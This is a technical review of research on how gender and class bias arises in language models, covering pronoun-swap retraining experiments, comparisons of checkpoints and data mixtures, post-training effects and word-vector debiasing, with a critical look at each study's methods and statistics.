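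Three programs of the time scored an average of 21.1 points higher, out of 100, on the pro-stereotypical sentences. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the gap came from the programs' training text, in which over 80 percent of the people and other entities referred to with a gendered pronoun were male. They added a second copy of the text with the genders swapped. They also replaced names with placeholders such as "E1", since otherwise "John went to his house" would have become "John went to her house".

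For the one neural network among the three, the gap on the harder sentences started at 26.6 points. Placeholders alone reduced it to 21.3, adding the swapped copy reduced it to 5.9, and also removing the gender direction from the network's word vectors reduced it to 1.1. The network's score on ordinary text dropped only from 67.7 to 66.3. The training text for the task therefore caused much of the bias, but some of it came from the other text used to train the word vectors.

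Researchers now call this method counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). A variant, counterfactual data substitution, replaces the original sentences with the swapped ones instead of keeping both.

### The Pythia experiment

Zhao and colleagues' program learned a single task from labelled examples. To repeat the experiment on a language model's pretraining, researchers need the exact text in its original order and a checkpoint to restart from. Biderman and colleagues released both for Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and then ran the first pronoun experiment of this kind.

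The researchers resumed training from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, using the same text in the same order but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights, altering the last 7 percent of training. For the 1.4-billion model, they also altered the last 21 percent, or 63 billion tokens.

They turned WinoBias into a multiple-choice test. The model was given a sentence about a mover and a librarian, for example, and had to choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means that the model always picked the stereotypical pronoun, and guessing would score 0.5. Retraining lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypical pronouns to favouring the opposite ones.

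Bias also fell at every model size on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version of it. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell only slightly. The paper shows all these changes in graphs but doesn't give exact figures.

Before the edit, the larger models were less stereotypical than the smaller ones on one bias test, WinoBias, but more stereotypical on the other, CrowS-Pairs. Biderman and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each result. They also note that the CrowS-Pairs scores were noisy during training, and leave open whether the model's bias was changing or the test is unreliable.

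Surprisingly, altering the text in the last 7 percent of training was enough to change the models' answers. Training programs make smaller adjustments to the weights as they go along, and by then Pythia's were down to about a tenth of their peak rate.

The experiment is weaker evidence about occupations, because the edit didn't target them. It removed masculine pronouns from all the text, so the models may have learned to prefer "her" everywhere. Half of WinoBias concerns jobs that women dominate, so a model that answered "her" to every question would score about 0.5, which counts as unbiased. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) found a general preference of this sort, for the male pronoun, in 22 of 28 models. It used sentences such as "We appreciate that he's here", which contain no other words that correlate with gender. A general preference for "her" would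 explain a fall towards 0.5, but not the largest model's fall below it.

The altered text must also have contained many phrases like "my husband said she", since nouns and names were unchanged. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has published the altered 1.4-billion-parameter model but recommends it only for studying the influence of pronouns.

### Swapping pronouns only where a profession appears

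Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a narrower edit to two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights:

1. They gave the model 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences and asked which profession the pronoun referred to. They kept the pairs where the model was right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other one. Only the pronoun's gender differs within a pair, so it must have changed the answer.
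2. In the stretch of training text just before that checkpoint, they searched for documents that mention the professions in these pairs.
3. They changed every stereotypical pronoun in those documents to the other gender. For "physician", every "he" became "she". A program that analyses grammar decided whether "his" should become "her" or "hers".
4. They returned to the preceding checkpoint, retrained the model on the edited stretch with the same settings and text order, and tested it again.

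They ran separate experiments for male-dominated and female-dominated professions:

| Model | Training steps repeated | Professions | Test pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5,500–6,000 | male-dominated | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | 5,500–6,000 | female-dominated | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | 2,000–2,150 | male-dominated | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
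| 7 billion | 2,000–2,150 | female-dominated | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The gap in accuracy between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences narrowed in all four cases. The smaller model had both the larger gap and the larger reduction. As with Pythia, the size of the reductions appears only in a chart.

Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each run three times, which proved necessary. Even runs that started from the same checkpoint and used the same text in the same order gave different results. They attribute this to the way training is spread across many processors. (Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and thousands of training steps can magnify the difference.)

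They don't report the size of this noise for the pronoun experiment, but they do for a related one on multiple-choice questions, where the accuracy of models retrained on unaltered text had a standard deviation of up to 5.4 percentage points between runs. With only 18 test pairs, one changed answer moves the gap by 5.6 points, so the result for the 7-billion-parameter model on female-dominated professions is the least certain of the four.

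Another problem is that the test pairs were chosen at a checkpoint where the model got every pro-stereotypical sentence right and every anti-stereotypical one wrong. This selection set the gap at 100 points, so any random change would shrink it. The reruns on unaltered text are the right comparison because chance shrinks the gap in those too.

### Why pronoun counts are not the whole cause

Nadkarni and colleagues' evidence about occupations is better than the evidence from Pythia, partly because their models had to choose a profession instead of a pronoun. A general shift towards "she" would not obviously lead a model to choose the physician over the secretary. The edit also worked in both directions, towards "she" for male-dominated jobs and towards "he" for female-dominated ones.

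Nadkarni and colleagues count a property of the text as a cause if changing it measurably changes the model's behaviour. By that definition, pronouns in documents about a profession are a cause of the bias. The researchers say their results show that pronouns are not the only cause.

Their parallel experiment on facts suggests how much such an edit can miss. They replaced the documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", just before the model would have learned it. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either part, 17 to 44 percent of the documents. Gender associations may likewise remain in earlier text, or in words such as "wife" and "Mr" that a pronoun swap doesn't change.

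It is also unclear which pronouns mattered. The profession and the pronoun only had to appear in the same document, so in an article about a hospital, the "he" that became "she" might have referred to the mayor. The model could have learned from sentences that call a physician "he", or from a general tendency for documents about physicians to mention men. Editing only the pronouns that refer to the profession would distinguish these explanations. Swapping the same number of pronouns in documents that don't mention the profession would be another useful check. In the experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues showed that accuracy on untargeted questions hardly changed, but they describe no similar control for gender.

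The repeated stretches were short and came early in pretraining. The effect might fade once the model returned to unaltered text, but nobody tested this. Pythia's edit came at the end of pretraining, and neither experiment altered a whole run. The tests also closely resemble the edits, since WinoBias tests how a model links pronouns to professions. A model could improve on it and still recommend different jobs to women and men.

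Post-training also affects a model's gender associations. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model to write about a person, giving only the person's occupation and whether they had a degree. After the first stage of post-training, which teaches a model from example answers, the odds that the model wrote about a woman were 2.31 times as high as before post-training, and after the last stage they were 3.14 times as high.

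The example answers contain only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, a difference Gadhia and colleagues consider too small to explain the shift. Most of the 15 occupations in the study are predominantly male in those answers. The original model couldn't follow instructions and so received a different prompt, which may explain part of the first jump. But the odds kept rising in the later stages, when the prompt stayed the same. Gadhia and colleagues can rule out a simple count as the explanation, but they can't identify the cause because they did not edit the examples and retrain the model.

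### Cheaper experiments on small models

Few researchers can afford to repeat the pretraining of a large model. A cheaper method is to train a finished model a little further on swapped text. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) did this with BERT and several of its relatives in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. Their bias score compares the probabilities that a model assigns to words such as "he" and "she" in sentences about professions. For the smaller version of BERT, the score fell from 1.27 to 0.08 for "he" and "she", and from 2.51 to 0.36 for "his" and "her", while performance on other tasks held up. Again, the score measures nearly the same thing that the edit changes, because training on swapped text leads the model to treat these words as interchangeable. And since BERT had already learned the association, the experiment can't show whether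 it would have formed without stereotyped text.

To test how pronouns in the training text affect a model, researchers have to edit the text before pretraining starts. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) makes this practical by using a small BERT-like model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. One pretraining run takes just over 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

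For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender flipped, which made the corpus 59 percent larger. Because a larger corpus could itself change the model, they also trained a control model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences added. Both models learned some grammar more slowly at first, but only the flipped sentences reduced bias substantially. Four runs of the flipped version with different random seeds gave similar results. The comparison with the control is the clearest evidence that the balance between female and male words matters, rather than the added text. The bias score averages results from CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, StereoSet, so it measures stereotypes in general, not occupational ones in particular.

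Trhlik and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the corpus by randomly changing people's gender and race. This reduced bias more than flipping words did. It also slightly improved the performance of the model trained on the corpus, possibly because the rewriting fixed badly written sentences.

Bias also fell significantly when Trhlik and colleagues deleted toxic and hateful sentences, which made up about 3.4 percent of all sentences in the corpus. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but reduced bias less.

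It is uncertain whether such results carry over to large models. Trhlik and colleagues applied several existing debiasing methods to their small model and to BERT, and found a correlation of 0.98 between the changes in the two models. However, they used a type of correlation that finds the best-matching combination of bias and performance scores. With only about eight methods to compare, this correlation would often be fairly high even if the changes in the two models were unrelated. BERT is also tiny by current standards, and they say that promising methods still need testing on larger models.

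*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) trained a small BERT model from scratch on 508 books, so any gender bias in the model had to come from them. But only editing the books and retraining the model can show which feature of the text is responsible.

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* that swapping words can also make a model worse at language, because the swapped sentences ignore the social context of gender and differ from ordinary text. They had a Llama model with 8 billion weights rephrase each swapped sentence with more context, then discarded the rephrased sentences that were most ambiguous for the smaller model they wanted to debias. They report less bias than with plain swapping and no loss of language ability.

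Having a language model rewrite the sentences may produce a better trained model, but a rewritten sentence differs from the original in much more than gender, so researchers can no longer tell which change had the effect. The rewriting model may also add associations of its own. Trhlik and colleagues suspected this after they had a Llama model rewrite toxic sentences instead of deleting them and bias fell surprisingly little.

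### What an experiment on class would look like

Nobody appears to have retrained a language model on text edited for class. Trhlik and colleagues changed gender and race in their rewrites, and Gadhia and colleagues varied people's education only in their prompts. *SocioEval* measured class bias only in models that were already trained, as did Arzaghi and colleagues.

The main obstacle is that class has no pronouns to swap. Writers convey it through what people own, do and worry about. Suppose a news story says that a plumber fell behind with the rent. Changing "plumber" to "surgeon" makes the story strange and also changes the occupation, whose class association the experiment is supposed to measure. Changing the rent to private school fees produces a different story. Swapping "rich" and "poor" would miss most of the relevant texts and would also alter phrases like "rich soil" and "poor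 eyesight".

Surnames may be the closest equivalent to pronouns for studying class. In Abdullah X's study, language models associated elite Chilean surnames with prestigious schools. Researchers could swap elite and common surnames throughout a corpus, retrain a small model and ask it the same questions. If the model then associated the common surnames with prestigious schools, the association must have come from the contexts in which the names appeared. This would be almost as clean an experiment as a pronoun swap, but it would only explain the class associations of names.

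For occupations or social groups, a language model could rewrite the texts. *FairFlow* (2024) describes how to train such a rewriter for any demographic attribute with little human effort. The method substitutes words directly, corrects the resulting errors, and uses the pairs of texts as training examples. Direct substitution would be difficult for class, and the rewriter might add associations it has learned about how rich and poor people live.

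Researchers could avoid rewriting text by replacing whole documents. To find out why models associate widows with poverty, for instance, they could follow Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment on facts. They would replace the documents that mention both widows and poverty with unrelated ones of the same length, retrain from the preceding checkpoint, and use Arzaghi and colleagues' poverty ratio to measure the association. This would also remove everything else those documents say about widows, so the researchers would need to compare the result with a second model, trained after replacing the same number of documents that mention widows but not poverty. They would also need several runs of each to allow for noise.

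## Bias across checkpoints, random seeds and data mixtures

Researchers can study the causes of bias by comparing models that others have already trained. This is cheaper than editing a corpus and retraining a model, which also tests only one possible cause at a time. Some developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training, or families of models that differ only in their random seed or their training text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored more than 780 such checkpoints, mostly from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families, to find when biases appear and what changes them.

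### Tests made of sentence pairs

Yahia and colleagues relied mainly on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. A pair in CrowS-Pairs typically makes the same statement about two different groups, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". StereoSet typically varies the description of a single group, for example by calling the people of Italy either lazy or diligent. Of the 1,677 pairs in the study's version of CrowS-Pairs, 320 concern gender and 190 fall into a single category for socioeconomic status or occupation. StereoSet covers gender, race, religion and profession, but not class.

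The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favours the stereotyped sentence, meaning that

log P(stereotyped) / bytes > log P(other) / bytes

P is the probability of the whole sentence, and the number of bytes is its length (one per letter or space in plain English). Without this division, longer sentences would usually come out as less probable. A score of 50 percent is supposed to mean that the model has no bias.

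Blodgett and colleagues argued in 2021 that it is often unclear what either test set measures. One StereoSet item, for example, pairs a sentence about an Asian chess player with one about a Hispanic chess player, and it isn't obvious why preferring the first should count as prejudice.

Before training, OLMo 2 1B has random weights and can't have learned any stereotypes, yet it scored 56.9 percent on gender and 20.7 percent on religion. Sentence length probably explains this. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so dividing by length favours the sentence with more letters per token. For example, if "Young" and "Old" are each one token, the untrained model will favour the sentence about young people because "Young" is longer. Likewise, "she" is longer than "he", and "Christian" is longer than "Jewish" or "Muslim". The change from the untrained score is therefore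 a better guide to learned bias than the distance from 50, though an imperfect one, because length may affect a trained model's score differently.

The researchers also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test with 6,864 questions on socioeconomic status. One question mentions a janitor and a scientist and asks who failed classes at school, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. BBQ was not a useful test of class bias here because the smaller models strongly preferred particular answer letters. The test spreads the stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, so a model that always answers "A" gets a bias score near zero, whatever associations it has.

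### When the scores rise

These are the CrowS-Pairs scores of OLMo 2 1B, in percent:

| Point in training | Gender | Socioeconomic | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 56.9 | 47.4 | 46.1 |
| step 10,000 (0.5% of pretraining) | 59.7 | 67.9 | 54.9 |
| step 130,000 (7%) | 63.4 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| end of pretraining | 64.7 | 71.1 | 59.7 |
| end of mid-training | 62.2 | 69.5 | 59.8 |
| finished assistant | 65.6 | 70.5 | 59.7 |

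(Mid-training is a short stage between pretraining and post-training.)

Yahia and colleagues say that bias emerged in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8 percent of pretraining. The table shows that nearly two-thirds of the overall rise came in the first 10,000 steps, by which point the model had been trained on about 21 billion of the 4 trillion tokens.

The socioeconomic score rose by 24 points over pretraining, mostly within the first 10,000 steps, while the gender score rose by only 8. In Pythia 1B, the socioeconomic score rose from 52.1 to 68.4, but the gender score only went from 57.8 to 58.4. Someone who saw only the final gender score might call it a mild bias, although the untrained model scored almost the same.

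Tests in earlier studies show that Pythia did learn something about gender, so these 320 pairs are a poor measure of what it learned. The socioeconomic result is firmer, because a rise of 16 or 24 points is well beyond the margin of error of about 7 points for 190 pairs. Smaller changes are mostly noise. For instance, OLMo's socioeconomic score rose from 61.1 to 68.4 between steps 140,000 and 150,000.

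Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes early because stereotypes are frequent co-occurrence patterns, which models learn along with the rest of the language. They report a correlation of 0.90 across OLMo's pretraining checkpoints between the CrowS-Pairs score and performance on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. The correlation was 0.58 for gender and 0.80 for socioeconomic status. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate.

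Their second analysis is better because it compares test items within a single checkpoint. For each item they computed

Δ = PMI(group, stereotyped word) − PMI(group, other word)

from a sample of the model's own training text, counting words as co-occurring if they were at most 40 words apart. For the example about Italy, Δ is positive if "Italy" is more strongly associated with "lazy" than with "diligent". They then correlated Δ with the model's preference across items, using ranks and adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

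The correlation between co-occurrence counts and model preferences was absent in untrained models. From step 2,000 onwards it was positive and statistically significant for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both test sets. In OLMo it rose steeply at first and then stayed fairly level, including through post-training. The paper plots the coefficients without stating their values, so it is hard to judge how much of a model's preference the counts explain. Something else in the text that varies with the counts could also be the cause.

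### How a model comes to represent gender

The pair tests show when a model's preferences change, but not how its representations change. Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, studied this in a small LSTM, a type of language model that preceded transformers. They trained it for 40 passes over 90 million tokens of Wikipedia and saved many checkpoints. At each one, they trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of female and male words, such as "daughter" and "son".

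The classifier was about 85 percent accurate after one pass and 93 percent after three. Meanwhile, information about gender became concentrated in one of the numbers that make up each word's vector. A classifier given only this number did no better than chance at first, but was about 90 percent accurate after four passes. Less than a third of the way through the first pass, training had already determined which number would hold this information.

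This number mainly distinguished female words from all others. Information marking words as male was spread over the rest of the vector. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models predict male words by default and female words only after an explicit cue.

The bias of occupation words developed in step with this. Early in the first pass, word frequency best predicted an occupation's bias. "Nurse", with 783 occurrences, acquired its female association sooner than "receptionist", with 66. Later, frequency mattered less, and the correlation between bias and the share of women and men in each job rose to about 0.4. PMI with female and male words in the training text correlated with the same labour statistics at only 0.33. The difference is small for a sample of 54 occupations, but it is consistent with models also learning gender associations indirectly,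 from words that occur near both "nurse" and "woman".

At the end of training, an occupation's bias in the word vectors correlated at about 0.6 with its bias in the model's sentence vectors. The study covers only one small model, so it can't show whether a modern transformer goes through the same phases. It also doesn't cover class associations.

### Ten seeds and 25 data mixtures

To separate the effect of the training text from the effect of chance, Yahia and colleagues used two existing collections of models. One contains ten Pythia models with 410 million weights that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the texts. The other, DataDecide, contains 25 models with about 1 billion weights, trained on different selections of text. Here is how the final CrowS-Pairs scores varied (SD is the standard deviation in percentage points):

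| Category | Pairs | Ten seeds: SD | Ten seeds: range | 25 mixtures: SD | 25 mixtures: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gender | 320 | 1.3 | 56.9–61.3 | 2.8 | 55.0–66.6 |
| socioeconomic | 190 | 1.5 | 59.0–63.7 | 2.3 | 62.6–72.6 |
| physical appearance | 72 | 5.9 | 45.8–65.3 | 3.9 | 56.9–72.2 |
| all pairs | 1,677 | 1.2 | 48.8–52.8 | 1.8 | 52.0–59.8 |

Changing the seed barely affected the overall score but moved the score for physical appearance by 19 points. The researchers conclude that an overall score can hide large differences within categories. They are right, but this category has only 72 pairs, so 19 points is 14 pairs. If the model assigns similar probabilities to both sentences in many of these pairs, small random differences in training could determine which sentence gets the higher probability. The seed also changed this score more than the choice of training text did, so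 a difference between two models' scores for physical appearance is weak evidence about their data.

The standard deviation of gender bias was twice as large across data mixtures as across seeds. The difference for socioeconomic status was smaller and could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the two collections differ in model size. Each mixture was also trained with only one seed, so the variation between mixtures includes variation between seeds.

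Some of the effects of particular mixtures look contradictory. Removing Reddit from a corpus called Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50 percent on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. When the developers mixed Dolma with another corpus, DCLM-Baseline, the StereoSet score did not always fall between the scores for the two separate corpora:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet score | 95% confidence interval |
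|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0 | 58.9–63.1 |
| 25% | 61.8 | 59.8–63.9 |
| 50% | 61.4 | 59.3–63.5 |
| 75% | 63.5 | 61.4–65.5 |
| 100% | 61.9 | 59.9–64.0 |

The table is compatible with data mixing having no effect, although Yahia and colleagues take it as a sign that the effects are complex. All the intervals overlap, and the 75 percent mixture is only 1.6 points above pure DCLM-Baseline. Two seeds of the same Pythia model can easily differ by that much.

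The lowest CrowS-Pairs score, 52.0, came from a model trained on the 3 percent of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier for educational web pages ranked highest. The model trained on all of DCLM-Baseline scored 59.2. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so this difference is harder to attribute to chance, though the researchers don't single it out. On StereoSet, however, the difference was only 2 points. Such a filter changes the text's subject matter, style and vocabulary all at once, so the result shows that the data can matter but not which feature is responsible.

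The 25 mixtures all consist largely of English web pages, and nobody designed them to differ in how they portray women or poor people. We would expect models trained on similar texts to have similar scores, so the small differences in scores don't show that the training text is unimportant.

### Models that do not copy the proportions in their text

Earlier evidence, such as the correlation between OLMo's gender scores and the share of women in its training passages, shows that models rank occupations by gender in the same order as in their training text. A correlation can't show whether models also reproduce the proportions of women and men in that text.

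*How far can bias go?* compared gender bias in OLMo 7B with gender bias in its training corpus, Dolma. The researchers retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the sentences that mention the occupation with only female words or only male words. Sentences with female words were more common for only 28 occupations, and their share was highest for homemaker, at 84.8 percent. They then had the model continue phrases such as "On a typical day, the nurse" and counted the gendered words in the continuations. Women appeared even less often in the continuations from the base model, which had only been pretrained, than in the training text.

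They describe this as slight amplification of bias, but their measure captures something narrower:

amplification = average over occupations of (share of women in outputs − share of women in text)

Suppose the share of women rises from 80 to 90 percent for nurses and falls from 10 to 0 percent for carpenters. Both stereotypes have become stronger, but the average change is zero. The measure therefore detects a general shift towards women or men but can miss exaggerated differences between jobs. The comparison may also be uneven, because it sets documents that mention a nurse anywhere against stories that begin with a nurse's typical day.

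Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, compared speech translation models with their training data word by word. The models translate spoken English into Spanish, French or Italian, where many words that describe the speaker have masculine and feminine forms. For example, the Italian translation of "I have become a student" uses "diventata" if the speaker is a woman and "diventato" if the speaker is a man. The models were trained on a single public corpus, so the researchers could count how often each form appeared in it. On average, 68 to 71 percent of the occurrences were masculine.

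When one of the systems, a transformer, translated into Spanish, it produced 197 feminine forms, 173 of which were the rarer form of the word. A system that simply chose the more frequent form of each word would rarely produce a feminine one. The researchers conclude that models don't just copy the associations of individual words.

That conclusion is correct, but the result is less surprising than it sounds, because the system had access to the speaker's voice, and a good translator uses the feminine form for a woman however rare that form is. Removing the audio is a better test of what the system learned from the text. Conti and colleagues did this by zeroing out the part of the network's signal that carries the audio. The transformer then gave the masculine forms an average probability of 74 to 81 percent, more than their share in the corpus. Conformer systems, which have a different architecture,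 gave them an average of only 63 to 64 percent, slightly less than their share.

Systems trained on the same corpus therefore amplified or reduced its masculine skew depending on how they were built. Architecture may not be the only reason, since the transformer handled several languages and each Conformer handled only one. The training data also never included a signal of zeros, so the systems' behaviour without sound may not exactly reflect what they learned from the text. The study did not cover class.

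*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* looked for gender preferences that the text should not have produced. For every word w, the researchers computed

δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

from the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. They then had ChatGPT write sentences with a pronoun and kept those in which every other word had a δ close to zero. They called a model neutral on a sentence if neither pronoun made it more than 1.65 times as probable as the other did. Across several test sets, the 28 models were neutral on only 9 to 41 percent of sentences. The researchers conclude that this may not be a simple effect of the training data.

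But PMI corrects for how common each pronoun is. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in the corpus, a word with a δ of zero will occur with "he" twice as often as with "she". A model that copied the corpus perfectly would favour "he" by two to one, and the test would count it as biased.

But the frequency of "he" can't explain all the results. On the shortest of the new sentences, Pythia 12B favoured "she" more often than "he" by 21 percentage points, and OLMo 7B by 48. OPT 6.7B, which was trained partly on the Pile, favoured "he" more often by 51 points. Yet all three models favoured "he" on WinoBias sentences that had passed the same filter. Phrases may have gender associations that their individual words lack, which a filter based on single words would miss. Removing duplicate documents from Pythia's training text made some versions more neutral and others less so, with no consistent pattern.

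### What "inherited from the data" can mean

An untrained network can't associate nurses with women because it hasn't learned what either word means. In this sense, a model gets all its gender and class associations from text. The rise in scores once training begins supports this, and the experiments with edited pronouns show that changing the text can change an association.

People often mean something stronger, namely that a model reproduces the proportions in its text. Pretraining does push models in this direction. If "she" follows a certain phrase 70 percent of the time and "he" follows it 30 percent of the time, a model that gives "she" a probability p has an average loss of

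L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is zero when 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. Any exaggeration or understatement increases the loss. A model with enough capacity and enough examples of every phrase would therefore match the proportions in the text exactly.

Real models fall short of this for several reasons. Most phrases are rare, and the model uses the same weights for all of them, so its prediction for a rare phrase depends heavily on similar, more common phrases. This could explain why Conti and colleagues found a general masculine lean rather than separate preferences for each word. The model also learns frequent patterns first, because they reduce the loss fastest, and training ends before it has learned every exception. The architecture determines which information, such as the speaker's voice, can affect the prediction, and the random seed can decide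 the outcome when the evidence in the text is nearly balanced.

The settings used to generate text can add further distortion. Developers often lower the temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, a 70 percent probability of "she" becomes 77 percent. *How far can bias go?* found that such settings made little difference to the base OLMo model, so they probably don't explain its lean towards men.

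A bias can therefore come from the training text even when it doesn't match the proportions in that text, because the training process can determine how strong the association becomes. Models trained on the same documents can also have different biases, as the ten Pythia models do.

### What post-training changes

Developers often rely on post-training to make a model less biased. For OLMo 2 1B it made little difference to the pair tests, as the table of checkpoints shows. Yahia and colleagues used patching to find out whether it had changed the internal processing behind the scores. They measured how strongly each model favoured the stereotyped sentences in StereoSet, using the average difference in log-probability per token, and compared three runs:

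1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally.
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vector of the word for the group or person, such as "girl", so that the model can hardly recognise it.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore the clean activation at one position in one layer.

The result is the share of the lost preference that the patch recovers:

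effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For gender in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the preference was 0.241 without noise and 0.145 with it. Restoring the first-layer activation at the group word recovered 70 percent of the loss, bringing the preference back to about 0.21.

A StereoSet score clearly reflects more than stereotypes. Noise removed 40 percent of the gender preference in OLMo and between 29 and 46 percent in the four base models, so most of the preference remained even when the models had little information about which group the sentence described. A model may favour one description simply because the word is more common, whichever group it describes. The noise may also have left some trace of the group word, so the share of the preference that is unrelated to the group could be smaller than these figures suggest.

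The researchers compared models before and after post-training by inserting the clean activation from one version into the corrupted run of the other. This worked as well as using the model's own activation. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the effect at the group word in the first layer differed by at most 0.024, and no difference was statistically significant. Post-training apparently left these representations in a form that both versions could use.

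The similarity of the weights makes this unsurprising. The cosine similarity between corresponding sets of weights before and after post-training was typically 0.987 or higher in all three families. The test sentences were also plain text, not requests from a user, so the experiment didn't examine how the models behave as assistants. (For OLMo, the researchers had to use the last mid-training checkpoint, because the weights of the base model released under the same name bear almost no resemblance to the assistant's.)

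Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training tripled the odds that OLMo 3 would write about a woman when given only a person's job and education. This does not necessarily conflict with the results above, because the two studies measure different things. If post-training doubled the odds of a woman for every job, the share of women would rise from 80 to 89 percent for nurses and from 10 to 18 percent for carpenters. The model would write about more women but still associate nursing with women and carpentry with men.

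In OLMo 3, after accounting for the stage of training, the odds that the model wrote about a woman were still 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. The model wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would predict in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and the gap grew with each stage. *How far can bias go?* found a similar shift in the older OLMo 7B. The base version of that model under-represented women. After the first stage of post-training the balance was more even, although construction and transport remained mostly male. In the final version women were the majority in most occupations, and manual jobs were split almost evenly.

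Post-training also affected stories about women and men differently when Gadhia and colleagues stated the person's gender. Stories about men became much more varied in content after every stage. Stories about women became slightly more varied after the first stage, but were no more varied than the base model's after the later ones. A test that only counts women and men would not detect this difference in variety.

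The same experiment offers some evidence about class because its prompts stated whether the person had a university degree. An automatic classifier rated how favourably each story portrayed its subject. A degree raised the rating by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.20 between women and men in the base model. Teachers and professors received the highest ratings and mechanics the lowest. A degree also doubled the odds that the model would write about a woman. The analysis estimates one average effect of education for all four versions of the model, so it can't show whether post-training strengthened or weakened the preference for graduates.

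## Removing stereotypes while keeping facts about gender

Many researchers try to delete gender associations from a trained model instead of retraining it on edited text. It is hard to remove the association between "nurse" and "woman" without also removing the fact that an uncle is a man.

### Subtracting the gender direction

To remove their gender direction g from word vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues used a method called hard debiasing. It first subtracts each gender-neutral word's component along g and rescales the result to length 1:

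w ← (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

"Nurse" then has a cosine of exactly zero with g. Words on a list of exceptions, such as "mother" and "queen", keep their gender. A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" until every neutral word is equally close to both. This loses a little useful information, because "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", and "grandmother" is not used that way. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the altered vectors could still solve analogies and group related words.

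Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained in the vectors after debiasing. They tested hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, a variant of GloVe that concentrates gender in the last number of each vector so that users can remove it. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and took the 500 most female and 500 most male of the rest. They then sorted the altered vectors for these words into two clusters by similarity alone. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time on either test.

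| | Original word2vec | Hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Subtracting one direction hardly changes how close neutral words are to each other. If two words have cosines a and b with the gender direction and s with each other, their new cosine is

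s′ = (s − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a cosine of 0.3 with the female end of the gender direction and 0.5 with each other. Removing that direction lowers the cosine between them to 0.41/0.91, or 0.45. If "plumber" is at −0.3 and has a cosine of 0.1 with "nurse", the removal raises that to 0.21. "Nurse" has lost its link to "she" but is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "plumber". Most words change far less. For two occupations with the average gender cosine of 0.08, a cosine of 0.5 with each other would drop only to 0.497.

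Gonen and Goldberg argue that these remaining similarities matter more than links to words like "she". A program that ranks job applications could learn to give higher scores to applications containing one group of stereotypically male words, and then do the same for similar words, without using the gender direction.

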